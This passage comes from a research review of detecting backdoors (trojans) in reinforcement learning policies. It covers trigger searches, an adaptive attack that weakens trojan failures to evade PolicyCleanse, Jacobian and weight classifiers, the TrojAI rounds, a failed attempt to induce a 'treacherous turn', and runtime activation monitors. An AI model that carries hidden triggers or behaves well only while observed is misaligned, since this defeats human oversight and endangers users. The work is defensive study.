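The stronger reply is that the searches found no triggers in clean agents, but this result depends on how hard the defender searches. Gleave and colleagues trained each opponent for 20 million steps and let it act throughout the game. Plan2Cleanse tries at most 1,000 sequences of about 10 steps on a humanoid, or about 10,000 steps in total, which is roughly 2,000 times fewer. PolicyCleanse also gives a clean agent time to recover while the opponent stands still. The experiments therefore support only the conclusion that a short search finds ways to make trojaned agents collapse but finds none for clean agents. A defender who searches for longer to find a better-hidden trojan is also more likely to find a way to topple a clean agent.

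The threshold for ants would be unreliable in games where a motionless or random opponent often wins. Gleave and colleagues found that such opponents won less than 1% of games in Sumo and You-Shall-Not-Pass. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, they won between 30% and 50%, partly because a goalkeeper who does nothing still wins if the kicker misses. If a clean agent loses 40% of the time against a motionless opponent, the median return and the median distance both come from wins. The threshold T then lies just beyond a typical win, and every ordinary loss counts as a trigger. If the agent loses 60% of the time, both medians come from losses, and even a real collapse would look normal.

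In the Sumo games, trained opponents were much less successful against ants than against humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to ant opponents having fewer joint positions they can use to confuse their victims. A collapsing ant may therefore be better evidence of a trojan than a collapsing humanoid, although an ant is more likely to cross its collapse threshold by chance than a humanoid is to fall.

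### Differences between the trojaned and clean agents

The clean and trojaned agents in the PolicyCleanse study differed in more than the trojan. All the trojaned agents were recurrent networks trained to imitate recorded games. In Run-To-Goal and You-Shall-Not-Pass, the clean agents were networks without memory, trained by reinforcement learning. A search that separates the two groups perfectly could therefore be detecting the difference in architecture or training rather than the trojan.

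Training by imitation is a plausible cause, because the agent sees only the situations in the recordings and may not know how to recover from unfamiliar ones. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that the trojaned Sumo humanoids, which even an untrained opponent could trigger, had overfitted to the way normal opponents move. The clean Sumo agents did have memory, so a difference in architecture cannot explain the trojaned agents' sensitivity. To isolate the trojan's effect, a study would need clean recurrent networks trained to imitate only the winning games.

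Chen and colleagues include a control called "normal agent", a trojaned policy that never encounters a trigger. It scored 0 in every environment, which shows that these policies do not collapse on their own. Their separate check on clean policies is more relevant because it used the full search, which found no triggers in any environment.

### Trojans that lose slowly

An attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse can try to evade it by training the agent to fail less severely when triggered. Guo and colleagues tested this with an attack that adjusts how badly the triggered agent performs. The attack starts with a range of possible returns from −1,000 to 1,000 and trains a failing policy to reach the midpoint. If PolicyCleanse finds a trigger within 5,000 iterations, the attacker tries a milder failure, and otherwise a worse one. Eleven halvings narrow the range to less than 1, and the attack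 took 10 to 13 rounds in practice. In all four games, it produced a trojan that escaped detection.

Guo and colleagues reply that such an attacker gives up most of the benefit. The attack's effectiveness fell by more than 19.6% in every game. In all but Run-To-Goal with humanoids, the triggered agent failed little more often than without a trigger. It also took 14% to 59% longer to fail, which would give a human more time to step in. This is a reasonable defence of PolicyCleanse against BackdooRL, but the test used only one agent per game, and Guo and colleagues accept that a more advanced attack might escape detection and remain effective.

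An attacker who doesn't need the agent to lose avoids this trade-off, because neither search selects for moves that hardly change the return. Chen and colleagues point out that the defender can replace the game's reward with a measure of an undesirable outcome, as they did by checking for falls and lost connections. However, the defender must know in advance what harm to look for.

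## Classifying policies by their sensitivities and weights

The searches in PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse fail if none of the moves they try activates the trojan. A defender can instead look for a trojan signature, a property of the network that differs between trojaned and clean policies and can be measured without finding the trigger. The defender measures this property in a set of policies labelled as trojaned or clean, trains a classifier on the measurements, and applies the classifier to the suspect policy.

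Detectors of this kind already existed for image classifiers. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri and colleagues feed a network a fixed set of patterns and use its outputs as a signature to judge whether it has a trojan, which takes only a few passes through the network. *Trojan Model Detection Using Activation Optimization* (2023) instead builds its signature by searching for inputs that strongly activate the network. The published results for policies concern two other signatures: how the outputs respond to small changes in the observation, and what the weights look like.

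### The Jacobian of a policy

Acharya and colleagues use the first of these. A policy network gives each action i a score z, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of these scores with respect to each number in the observation s:

$$J_{ij}(s)=\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial s_j}$$

A clean agent facing lava should have a negative derivative for stepping forward, because more lava ahead should make that action less attractive. Reese and colleagues show an example of a trojaned agent with no such negative values. They attribute this to the attacker's rewards distorting the agent's view of which states are bad.

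A policy with two inputs shows how this can happen. Let x₁ be 1 if there is lava ahead and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if the goal lies in that direction. Both of the following policies give turning a score of x₁, but they score stepping forward differently:

$$z_{\text{clean}}=2x_2-3x_1$$

$$z_{\text{trojaned}}=2x_2-6x_1+3x_1^2$$

When x₁ is 0 or 1, the two formulas give the same result, so the policies behave identically in every clean state. Suppose the trigger doubles every number in the observation. When lava is ahead and the goal is beyond it, the observation changes from (1, 1) to (2, 2). The clean policy gives stepping forward a score of −2 and turning a score of 2, so the agent turns. The trojaned policy gives stepping forward a score of 4, so the agent steps into the lava.

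The Jacobians at the clean observation (1, 1) already differ. The top row is for stepping forward and the bottom row for turning:

$$J_{\text{clean}}=\begin{pmatrix}-3&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{trojaned}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The trojaned policy avoids this lava square, but its derivative with respect to lava is 0. The defender can see the difference without doubling an observation.

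At (0, 1), where there is no lava ahead, the same derivative is −3 for the clean policy but −6 for the trojaned one. The average over the two states is −3 for both policies, so it can't distinguish them. The detector must therefore use the whole set of states, but the order in which the defender lists them should not affect its result.

Acharya and colleagues use a DeepSets network, which has this property. It applies one function φ to the features of each state, adds up the results, and applies a second function g to the total:

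$$\text{score}=g\left(\sum_k \varphi\big(J(s_k),H(s_k)\big)\right)$$

If φ squares the lava derivative, the sum is 9 + 9 = 18 for the clean policy and 0 + 36 = 36 for the trojaned one. H is the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how undecided the policy is. H doesn't distinguish the two policies in this example, because they have the same action probabilities in every clean state.

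Ignoring the order also leaves less to learn. Reese and colleagues work out the general form of an order-blind function of N numbers, up to squares and products:

$$a+b\sum_i x_i+c\sum_i x_i^2+d\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2$$

The restriction leaves four coefficients however many numbers there are. Without it, N numbers would require N² + N + 1 coefficients, or 10,101 for 100 numbers. Having fewer coefficients matters because a reference set may contain only a few hundred policies. On the lava grids, each observation has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers. The detector uses derivatives for each of the three actions and for the agent's value estimate, so each state would contribute 4 × 147 = 588 derivatives.

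To calculate these derivatives, a defender needs the policy's weights, a collection of clean states, and the value network, which a buyer may not have. Reese and colleagues add that the states have to come from long enough episodes, and suggest using a trigger search to find more states in which the agent is close to failing.

### Results on two lava grids

The experiments used two TrojAI environments. In LavaWorld, the trigger multiplies every number in the observation by one constant and adds another, as in the example above. In Randomized LavaWorld, which places its lava at random, the trigger is the lava cross. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld and 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld. An AUC of 0.98 means that if you pick a clean policy and a trojaned one at random, the clean one looks more suspicious about one time in 50.

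The result on Randomized LavaWorld is more informative than the one on LavaWorld. Observations in both are grids of whole numbers that stand for things such as walls and lava, so a derivative describes a change that the environment never produces on its own. LavaWorld's trigger makes roughly that kind of change, which favours the method. Randomized LavaWorld's trigger, a cross of lava, uses only ordinary values and so doesn't give the method this advantage.

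It is also the test of transfer, since Reese and colleagues say the detector needed no tuning for the new environment. They may have applied a classifier trained only on LavaWorld policies to the new ones, in which case it detected trojans with a type of trigger absent from its training data. Or they may have retrained the classifier with the same settings, which would show only that Jacobians are useful features in both environments. Acharya and colleagues say their results cover transfer to new environments and modified architectures, which fits the first reading better.

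Even on that reading, the transfer is between similar tasks. Both environments are grids with the same kind of observation, and both trojans send the agent into lava. A detector could succeed on both by checking whether the agent has a normal aversion to lava, but that check would miss a trojan that makes a robot stand still or take a detour. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) built trojaned agents in four environments, focusing on in-distribution triggers. Those agents could provide a broader test.

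### Weight analysis

Weight analysis doesn't run the policy at all, so it needs neither a clean environment nor any observations. The TrojAI teams tried several versions.

The simplest method summarises each layer by statistics such as its smallest, largest and average weights, and the spread and skewness of those weights. It also uses singular values, which measure how strongly the layer's weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. One statistic, the stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. A layer with singular values of 2, 2 and 1 has a stable rank of 9/4 = 2.25. If a trojan strengthened one direction so that the values became 4, 2 and 1, the stable rank would fall to 21/16, or about 1.3. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns which combinations of statistics indicate a trojan.

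A second version makes histograms of the weights and singular values in each layer and feeds them to a network that ignores the order of the layers. A third uses individual weights. It picks the 25 most informative blocks of parameters, selects the 1,000 weights that best separate clean from trojaned policies, and fits a linear classifier to them. The table gives the AUC of each method, with the cross-entropy in brackets where Reese and colleagues report it. The linear classifier's results are for their base configuration.

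| Signature | LavaWorld | Randomized LavaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobians and entropy | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Weight statistics | 0.99 (0.09) | 0.95 (0.23) |
| Histograms | 0.98 (0.20) | – |
| Linear classifier on weights | 1.00 (0.08) | 0.89 (0.69) |

The weight statistics took about 10 minutes to compute for all the LavaWorld policies together, whereas PolicyCleanse can take hours on a single policy.

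On Randomized LavaWorld, the linear classifier ranked policies fairly well, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, the same as assigning every policy a probability of 0.5. It must have given some policies a high probability of being in the wrong class. A buyer judging a single policy would have no others to rank it against and would have to rely on that probability.

Another problem with individual weights is that swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their connections, moves weights to new positions without changing what the network does. Sorting the weights within each block removes this ambiguity, though it also discards their positions. For a handwritten-digit classifier trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For policies, sorting didn't help. The AUC stayed at 1.00 on LavaWorld and fell slightly, from 0.89 to 0.87, on Randomized LavaWorld.

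The reason unsorted weights work so well on policies is not obvious. The first and last layers may provide much of the signal, because the inputs and actions always come in the same order. Or the policies may have started from related weights. Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI trained models from scratch whenever possible, because copies fine-tuned from one source have similar weights, which makes trojans much easier to spot.

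### Why the signal fades in large networks

A larger network can spread a trojan over more weights. Suppose a trojan has to raise the input to one neuron by 1, and that input is the weighted sum of 100 signals of strength 1. The trojan can do this by changing each weight by 0.01. If the weights naturally vary by about 0.1 between policies, each change is a tenth of the normal variation. With 10,000 signals, each weight has to change by only 0.0001. Weights also tend to be smaller in wide layers, so their natural variation might be only 0.01, but each change would still be just a hundredth of that.

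A detector could recover the signal by adding up all the changes if it had the direction of each one, but it would have to learn 10,000 directions from a small reference set.

Reese and colleagues found that detection accuracy fell as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. They advise caution in interpreting this result, because larger models also give the detector more features to overfit and because different architectures are hard to compare. They also expect spare capacity to make trojans harder to detect, because a large network with an easy task has many weights it hardly needs, and a trojan can occupy those.

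The evidence from policies is mixed. In the Safety Gymnasium round, which used simulated robots, eight detectors from four teams were right about 95% of the time on shallow networks and 84% on deeper ones. But they were right 94% of the time on wide networks and 85% on narrow ones, the opposite of what the size argument predicts. These figures don't separate detectors that use weights from those that don't.

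### Where the reference set comes from

All these classifiers need a reference set of labelled models, which few buyers could make for themselves. The number of models needed depends on the kind of model. In a controlled test on small image classifiers, a classifier trained on sorted weights reached an AUC above 0.95 with only 20 training models. Some later TrojAI rounds supplied just one clean and one trojaned model to test whether detectors could work with so few.

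One weight test can work without a reference set. If a trigger causes any image to be classified as one target class, the final layer has to map a much wider range of features to that class, so the weights leading to it tend to have an unusually large sum. Suppose the sums for five classes are 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 3.5. Dixon's Q test divides the gap between the outlier and the closest other value by the full range, which gives 2.0/2.5 = 0.8, and a high value suggests a trojan.

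This might work on a policy whose trigger always forces the same action. It should not work on the lava trojans, because the agent may have to turn before stepping into lava, so no single action stands out. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* also found that differences of this kind in the final layer did not carry over from image classifiers to these larger models.

A reference set is not enough if the suspect policy comes from a different population. Reese and colleagues warn that compressing a network, for example by removing weights or storing them less precisely, can imitate or hide the pattern a detector looks for. A seller might compress a policy for ordinary reasons. A suspect policy trained with a different algorithm, or for much longer, could also have weights unlike anything in the reference set.

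### Trojans or traces of training

A classifier trained to separate trojaned policies from clean ones will use any difference between them, including differences unrelated to the trojan. In Randomized LavaWorld, TrojAI's software could guarantee that an agent encountered the lava cross during training. If trojaned agents encountered many more crosses than clean agents did, a detector could achieve a high AUC by recognising the effects of that exposure. A good control would be clean policies trained with equally frequent crosses but normal rewards. A detector that also flagged these policies would be responding to the training data rather than the trojan.

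Detectors may also be less accurate on policies that perform better. In the Colorful Memory round, where agents had to remember an object seen earlier, 17 detectors were right 95% of the time on policies with lower average rewards and 85% on the rest. In Safety Gymnasium, accuracy was 94% on policies with lower success rates and 84% on the most successful. This may be because detectors rely partly on flaws left by imperfect training, which a careful attacker would avoid. But the lower-reward group in Colorful Memory contained only eight policies, and a similar analysis of Randomized LavaWorld was too inaccurate to support any conclusion.

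### Detector overfitting

The linear classifier shows how easily a detector can overfit. It takes 1,000 weights from each policy as input, and the LavaWorld reference set had 238 policies. A linear classifier can normally separate 238 points in 1,000 dimensions perfectly even if their labels are random, so good results on the reference set don't show that it can detect trojans in other policies.

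Reese and colleagues looked for overfitting in an image classification round from February 2021. They compared each detector's results on the public training models with its results on two hidden sets, one that teams could submit to repeatedly and one that was held back. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones. Detectors did not do noticeably better on the first hidden set than on the second, so the teams do not seem to have fitted their detectors to the leaderboard.

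A bigger problem is that detectors can do poorly outside the round they were built for. Reese and colleagues ran the detectors from this round and the two image classification rounds before it on the models from all three. One team's detectors for the second round did well on that round but poorly on the other two. Another team's detectors became more general over time, and some of its submissions to the last round also worked well on the first. These tests are only indirect evidence about detectors for policies, but those detectors came from the same competition and had similarly small reference sets.

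A high score also doesn't give the buyer a trigger to show the seller. Trigger restoration produces an input that anyone can try on the agent, whereas a signature gives only a probability, which may reflect an unusual training method rather than a trojan. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen, then searching for a trigger in the models it flags. This saves time if most models are clean, but trojaned models that pass the screen are never searched.

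## The TrojAI competition rounds on reinforcement learning agents

Much of the evidence for these classifiers comes from TrojAI, a competition that tested detectors on models the detectors' developers had never seen. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. According to Reese and colleagues, the organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. Most were image classifiers, language models or malware detectors, but four rounds in 2023 and 2024 used reinforcement learning agents, with 1,912 policies in total. Those four rounds tested only detection, while the rounds on trojan removal used image classifiers and language models. According to the programme, completely removing trojans is still an unsolved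 problem.

### Testing on hidden policies

In each round, NIST published a labelled training set of policies and kept a test set and a holdout set hidden. The test set determined the official scores, and NIST used the holdout set to check whether teams were fitting their detectors to the test set.

Each team packed its detector into a container, a file that includes all the software a program needs, and NIST ran it on a machine without internet access. For each policy, the detector returned a probability that the policy was trojaned. Teams could submit about every 12 hours. NIST did not send them the test policies because researchers might then have solved some cases by hand, and the programme's goal was to develop detectors that work automatically.

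The main score was first cross-entropy and later AUC. Suppose a detector gives two trojaned policies trojan probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and two clean ones 0.7 and 0.2. The four penalties are 0.11, 0.51, 1.20 and 0.22, and the cross-entropy is their average, 0.51. That beats the 0.69 from always answering 0.5, but misses the organisers' early target of 0.345. A detector would just meet that target if it gave the correct answer a probability of 0.71 every time.

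The AUC is the fraction of trojaned-clean pairs in which the trojaned policy scores higher. The trojaned policy at 0.9 scores higher than both clean policies, and the one at 0.6 scores higher than only one. That makes three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

The two measures can disagree about which detector is better. In a round on malware in PDF files, one team submitted a detector that only ever answered 0 or 0.92. It had the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and an AUC of 0.958. Another of the team's detectors had the highest AUC, 0.992, but a cross-entropy of 0.244. If half of the 120 test models were trojaned, the first detector's scores fit one that caught all 60 trojans and raised five false alarms:

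$$\frac{60\times0.083+5\times2.53}{120}\approx0.147,\qquad 1-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{5}{60}\approx0.958$$

The factor of one half is there because a tied pair counts as half right. Answering 0.92 instead of a probability closer to 1 limited the loss from each false alarm to 2.53, which improved the cross-entropy but did not make the detector better at telling the models apart.

### LavaWorld

The organisers began looking at reinforcement learning soon after TrojDRL appeared. They avoided Atari because a patch in a game frame was too similar to the image trojans they already had. Three of their four environments use MiniGrid, a library of simple grid worlds that they could easily modify.

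LavaWorld is the grid with a single gap in the line of lava. The numbers in its observations normally lie between 0 and 10, and the trigger rescales and shifts them all. For example, if it doubles each number and adds 1, a 3 becomes a 7 and a 10 becomes a 21. When the trigger is present, the trojaned agent walks into the lava instead of to the goal.

The organisers planted this behaviour by mixing normal and triggered episodes during training and rewarding the agent for entering lava whenever the trigger was present. The best mix varied between trojans. The published formula for the altered reward doesn't match this description, presumably by mistake. It rewards the agent for reaching the goal slowly and gives no reward for entering lava.

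This trigger changes every number, which is a problem for defences such as Neural Cleanse and BIRD that look for small triggers by penalising large changes. It would be easy to notice while the agent is running, since a check for values above 10 would catch the earlier example. It is harder to judge the policy beforehand, without having seen the trigger.

### Randomized LavaWorld

Randomized LavaWorld scatters the lava at random but always leaves a path to the goal. Its trigger is the five-square lava cross, and the trojaned agent walks into one of its squares. Because the cross can occur naturally, the organisers only had to change the reward.

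The altered reward stayed in force until the end of the episode, even if the agent turned away from the cross. A simple network without memory is enough for this task. Such an agent keeps no record of having seen a cross once the cross is out of view, but it can still collect the altered reward by going straight to the cross while it is visible.

A defender can't rely on the lava cross looking unusual. The cross is also harder to test for than a strange patch, because a clean agent should change its route when one appears. A change of behaviour near a cross is therefore not suspicious in itself, and the defender has to check whether the agent walks into it.

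The organisers also limited how much teams could learn from examples. In the launch notice, *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*, Majurski (2023) told teams that they would start with one example policy and get more once scores stopped improving. The leaderboard would record which version of the training data was available for each submission. The full training set eventually contained 222 policies.

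The Jacobian detector's AUC of 0.98 may have come from a classifier trained only on LavaWorld. Reese and colleagues label the dataset behind that result "rev1". If the label refers to the first stage of the release, the team had only one policy from the new environment, too few to retrain the classifier. Transfer from LavaWorld is plausible because the table of derivatives has the same shape regardless of network size.

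The networks in the two rounds seem to have differed greatly in size. Dividing each dataset's size by its number of policies gives about 0.3 megabytes per policy for LavaWorld and 69 for Randomized LavaWorld. The AUC of the linear classifier on weights fell from 1.00 to 0.89 between the two rounds, which may therefore be due to the larger networks rather than the natural-looking trigger.

### Colorful Memory

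The agent in Colorful Memory starts in a room that contains an object, such as a key. It then follows a corridor to a junction, where it has to turn left or right. One branch leads to the same kind of object and the other to a different one. The agent can't see the first object from the junction, so it needs a recurrent network to remember it.

Every wall square has a random colour, and the trigger is a particular pattern of these colours. In one example, the squares of the far wall and two squares beside the corridor's exit are all grey. After seeing the pattern, the trojaned agent goes to the wrong object. The agent can no longer see the pattern by the time it reaches either object, so it has to remember the pattern too.

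As with the BackdooRL agents, the observations at the moment of failure would therefore not reveal the trigger. The failure is also hard to see in the agent's movements, because it walks through the maze normally and makes the wrong choice only at the end. A clean agent that forgot the object and guessed would make the same choice half the time.

A defender who runs the agent in randomly coloured mazes would also almost never see the trigger. Reese and colleagues list several patterns, each made of nine numbers from 0 to 4, which are presumably colours. If each of the nine squares is equally likely to be any of the five colours, a given pattern has a 1 in 5⁹ chance of appearing, or about one in two million.

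Still, the design may make some kinds of detection easier. Wall colour is irrelevant to the agent's normal task, so a clean policy can ignore it, but a trojaned policy has to respond to it. A detector could look for that response without knowing the pattern. This clue is absent in Randomized LavaWorld because every agent there has to pay attention to lava. Reese and colleagues also accept that the task is a weak test of memory, since the agent has to update its memory only once to solve it.

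### Modified Safety Gymnasium

In the last environment, a small vehicle drives through a three-dimensional scene to a green target while avoiding a red obstacle. It controls its left and right wheels separately, with continuous values. Its sensor covers all directions and reports the target, the obstacle and any bystanders on separate channels. The bystanders are cubes that normally wander at random and do not get in the way.

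Here the trigger is the bystanders' position relative to the vehicle, for example on both sides of it or following behind. When the bystanders are in the trigger position, the trojaned vehicle drives towards the obstacle instead of the target. The organisers trained this behaviour by reversing the reward whenever the bystanders were in that position.

An attacker can set off this trojan without tampering with the sensor, which makes it the most realistic of the four. Like the simulated robots, the vehicle has no fixed list of actions to check, and any restored trigger must match possible cube positions.

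A search like PolicyCleanse's, with the defender controlling the cubes, seems well suited to this case because the trigger is a formation rather than a long sequence of precise movements, so there is much less to search. But as with the wall colours, a clean vehicle has no reason to respond to the cubes, whereas a safe car in real traffic has to react when other cars surround it. A detector would have to distinguish that reaction from a trojan.

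### Leading scores

The table shows the sizes of the rounds and their leading results.

| Round | Training / test / holdout policies | Size per policy | Leading detector | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | 238 / 238 / 238 | 0.3 MB | Linear classifier on weights | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 222 / 296 / 296 | 69 MB | SRI International | 1.00 | 0.06 |
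| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | 48 / 48 / 48 | 33 MB | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | 80 / 80 / 80 | 1 MB | Perspecta-IUB | 0.999 | 0.12 |

SRI also developed the Jacobian method, and Reese and colleagues present both in their chapter on restoring triggers. SRI's result in the table may therefore come from a later version of that method. They treat the detectors in the two later rounds as black boxes and list scores by team, so it is unclear which methods worked best in those rounds.

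When the test set is small, a single policy can visibly change the AUC. If half of the 48 test policies in Colorful Memory were trojaned, there were 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of one trojaned and one clean policy, and an AUC of 0.981 means that about 11 pairs were ranked in the wrong order. One trojaned policy that scored below 11 of the clean ones could account for all of them. In Safety Gymnasium, an AUC of 0.999 corresponds to only one or two wrongly ordered pairs out of 1,600.

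AUC and cross-entropy again diverged widely on Randomized LavaWorld. Six detectors from the team Perspecta had an average AUC of 0.999, but their average cross-entropy of 0.448 missed the early target. A detector that gave every trojaned policy a 0.64 probability of being trojaned and every clean one 0.36 would have a perfect AUC and about the same cross-entropy, because its probabilities would be needlessly cautious.

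Among detectors that passed a minimum standard, the average AUC was 0.989 in Randomized LavaWorld, 0.947 in Colorful Memory and 0.950 in Safety Gymnasium. The later environments may have been harder, but the teams also had far fewer training policies in the last two rounds, which could explain the lower scores. These averages leave out the detectors that did badly, so they are a poor guide to how a typical attempt fared.

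### What made a policy hard to judge

Reese and colleagues also examined which policies the detectors got wrong. They selected detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUC of at least 0.85, then trained a decision tree to imitate each one. A decision tree applies a series of simple tests, such as whether a policy's success rate is above some value. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features behind it, to estimate how much each property of a policy mattered.

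They left LavaWorld out of this analysis. The trees had an F1 score of only 53% for Randomized LavaWorld, where the analysis supported no conclusions. The scores were 97% for Colorful Memory and 100% for Safety Gymnasium, which they consider reassuring. However, they did not limit the trees' depth and seem to have scored the trees partly on their training data. A deep enough tree can memorise 80 policies, so a perfect score does not show that the tree found the real reasons for a detector's mistakes.

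The margins of error also look too small. In Safety Gymnasium, for example, the accuracies of 94% on wide networks and 85% on narrow ones have margins of 2.7 and 3.9 percentage points. They come from counting 320 independent judgements per group, but each group contains only 40 policies, each judged by all eight detectors. If the detectors tended to fail on the same policies, the true margins could be as large as 7.5 and 11 points, and the two ranges would overlap. The same problem affects the comparison between shallow and deep networks.

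Some findings on Colorful Memory concern a single policy. Reese and colleagues report a detection accuracy of only 29% for one pattern of wall colours. The figure comes from 17 judgements, so 5 of the 17 detectors were right about the one policy with that pattern. This does not show that the pattern is hard to detect in general, though it would be worth finding out why so many detectors got this policy wrong.

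Accuracy in that round may also have depended on the value network. It was 82% on the 24 policies whose value network had two hidden layers of 32 units, and 92% on the other 24. The size of the policy network's hidden layers made little difference. This suggests that some detectors examined the value network, though with so few policies the difference could also be due to chance.

### How far the scores carry over

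Unlike many studies of single defences, the rounds test whether a detector works on policies its developers have never seen, under a protocol they do not control. But the same organisers trained both the hidden and the public policies, with the same software and the same kind of trigger. NIST warns in *Results*, its guide to the leaderboard, that scores apply only to the dataset used and do not indicate how good a detector is in general.

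The competition rounds differ from a real purchase in the share of policies that are trojaned. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the share in the competition as known, and it was roughly half across the programme. Suppose a detector that is well calibrated for such a mixture gives a policy a 0.9 probability of being trojaned, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one policy in 100 on the market is trojaned, the odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. A buyer who took the 0.9 literally would reject many clean policies.

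The organisers also selected which policies to include, leaving out 349 from Randomized LavaWorld, 396 from Colorful Memory and 240 from Safety Gymnasium. According to NIST, some of its leftover models were extras, while others were not accurate enough or had trojans that did not work reliably enough. This selection makes the test cleaner, since a detector can't score well just by recognising bad training. But buyers will also encounter mediocre clean policies, and the rounds provide little evidence of how often a detector would mistake those for trojaned ones.

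Scores on the first two environments will also be less informative in future because NIST has published the holdout sets, Randomized LavaWorld's in August 2025 and LavaWorld's a week later. Researchers can now use these policies to train better detectors, but they will need new hidden policies to test those detectors.

### An attempt to produce deception without planting it

The organisers also tried to create agents that would learn to hide bad behaviour without anyone planting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well while people can still stop it and pursues its own goal once they can't. The organisers built simple environments in which a signal or another agent represented the observer, and designed them so that an agent would get more reward by making such a turn.

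None of the agents learned the behaviour through ordinary training. The team easily planted it by altering the training data or by having the agent imitate examples, so a network can represent this kind of behaviour. Ordinary training may have failed because an agent learning by trial and error has to misbehave at the right moment, and often enough, to discover that doing so increases its reward.

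Reese and colleagues give few details of these experiments, and a failure in simple environments is weak evidence about more capable agents. Because of that failure, however, every trojan in the four rounds was planted by changing the policy's rewards. A detector that learned to recognise the effects of those changes might miss an agent that had become deceptive under its normal rewards.

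## Recognising a triggered episode while the agent runs

A policy can pass every test before deployment and still carry a trojan, especially if the trigger never appeared during testing. Its owner can also monitor the agent at work and step in when something looks wrong. At each step t, the monitor calculates a score g from what it has recorded so far, and it raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds a threshold τ:

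$$t_{\text{alarm}}=\min\{t : g_t>\tau\}$$

If the trigger appears at step 40 and a monitor raises an alarm at step 46, the detection delay is six steps. An alarm before step 40 is a false alarm. The monitor can use only the steps so far, while someone judging a finished episode can use all of it, including the failure.

The score can draw on several signals:

| Signal | What the defender needs | When it can change | What it tends to miss |
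|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Clean observations | When the trigger appears | Triggers that look ordinary |
| Activations | Weights and clean runs | When the trigger appears | Triggers that leave activations in their normal range |
| Actions | Clean runs | When behaviour changes | Harm that resembles normal play |
| Values and rewards | Value network and rewards | When the trigger appears, or only after the harm | Trojans that leave value estimates normal |

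### A missing tile in Breakout

Observations are most useful for detecting a trigger that looks unlike anything in normal play. For Breakout, Vyas and colleagues copied the TrojDRL attack but changed the trigger to a missing tile. Tiles disappear throughout the game as the ball hits them, so one more gap does not stand out.

Vyas and colleagues then tried to clean the observations with safe-subspace projection, which keeps only the kinds of variation found in clean frames. Against a white 3×3 patch in the corner, cleaning raised the agent's score above its normal level. Against the missing tile, the score did not recover however many clean samples the method used, and changing the number of dimensions it kept made little difference. This is probably because tile pixels vary in every clean game, so the filter lets changes in them through. An alarm based on how much of each frame the filter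 removes would fail to detect the missing tile for the same reason.

### Abnormal activations on a lava grid

A trojaned network has to respond to its trigger, however ordinary the trigger looks, or the agent's action would not change. Vyas and colleagues therefore looked for this response in the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce for each observation. They tested the idea on a lava grid rather than Breakout, with the lava cross as the trigger. They trained one clean and one trojaned agent using PPO and a convolutional network, a type designed for images. Both agents succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes without the trigger.

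One study examined 256 neurons in a trojaned agent's policy network, without specifying the layer. For each neuron, it used the Mann-Whitney U test to compare activations in 3,219 samples with the cross in view and 3,682 with the goal in view. The test pairs every cross sample with every goal sample and counts how often the cross sample has the higher activation. If activations have the same distribution in both sets, the cross sample should be higher in about 50% of pairs. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05) for some neurons but not for others.

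With so many samples, significance is a low bar. If the samples are independent, the standard deviation of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+m+1}{12nm}}=\sqrt{\frac{3219+3682+1}{12\cdot3219\cdot3682}}\approx0.007$$

so a neuron passes if the cross sample is higher in just 51.4% of pairs. Testing 256 neurons at the 5% level would also produce about 13 significant results by chance. A bigger problem is that a cross and a goal are different objects, so a clean network should respond to them differently too. The same test on the clean agent would show how much of the difference comes from the trojan, but Vyas and colleagues do not report one.

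Their detector does not depend on this comparison. It learns the normal range of 64 neurons from 10,000 clean episodes, then counts the activations h that fall outside it. The best version puts the limits q at the 2nd and 98th percentiles:

$$g=\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\big[h_j<q_j^{0.02}\ \text{ or }\ h_j>q_j^{0.98}\big]$$

In clean play, each neuron is outside its range 4% of the time, so the average count for 64 neurons is about 2.6 per step. If the neurons varied independently, the standard deviation would be 1.6 and a count of 10 would be very unusual. But neurons in the same network tend to vary together, so real counts spread more widely.

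This version produced the 92% detection rate and 3% false alarm rate. Vyas and colleagues report the highest AUC as 0.96 in their introduction but 0.98 in their results. They tried nine pairs of percentiles with 80 thresholds each, and a defender who has never seen the trigger could not tell which of the 720 settings works best. This probably matters little here, because most of the nine pairs had an AUC above 0.95 and the defender can set the threshold from the false alarm rate on clean episodes. The more serious limitation is that all the results come from one trojaned agent and one kind of trigger.

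The detector also measures how unusual the activations are, whatever the cause, so a harmless scene that was missing from the clean episodes could set it off. In a car, handing control to the driver in an unfamiliar situation may be sensible anyway, as long as it does not happen too often.

The published verdicts apply to whole episodes, and Vyas and colleagues leave the timing of activations to future work. If each sample is one step, the cross was in view for only about three steps per episode, so an alarm would have very little time to keep the agent out of the lava. The detector's response time is also unclear. Its thresholds go up to 80, more than the 64 neurons, so the count may cover several steps. In that case, long clean episodes would also build up high counts.

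### Improbable actions

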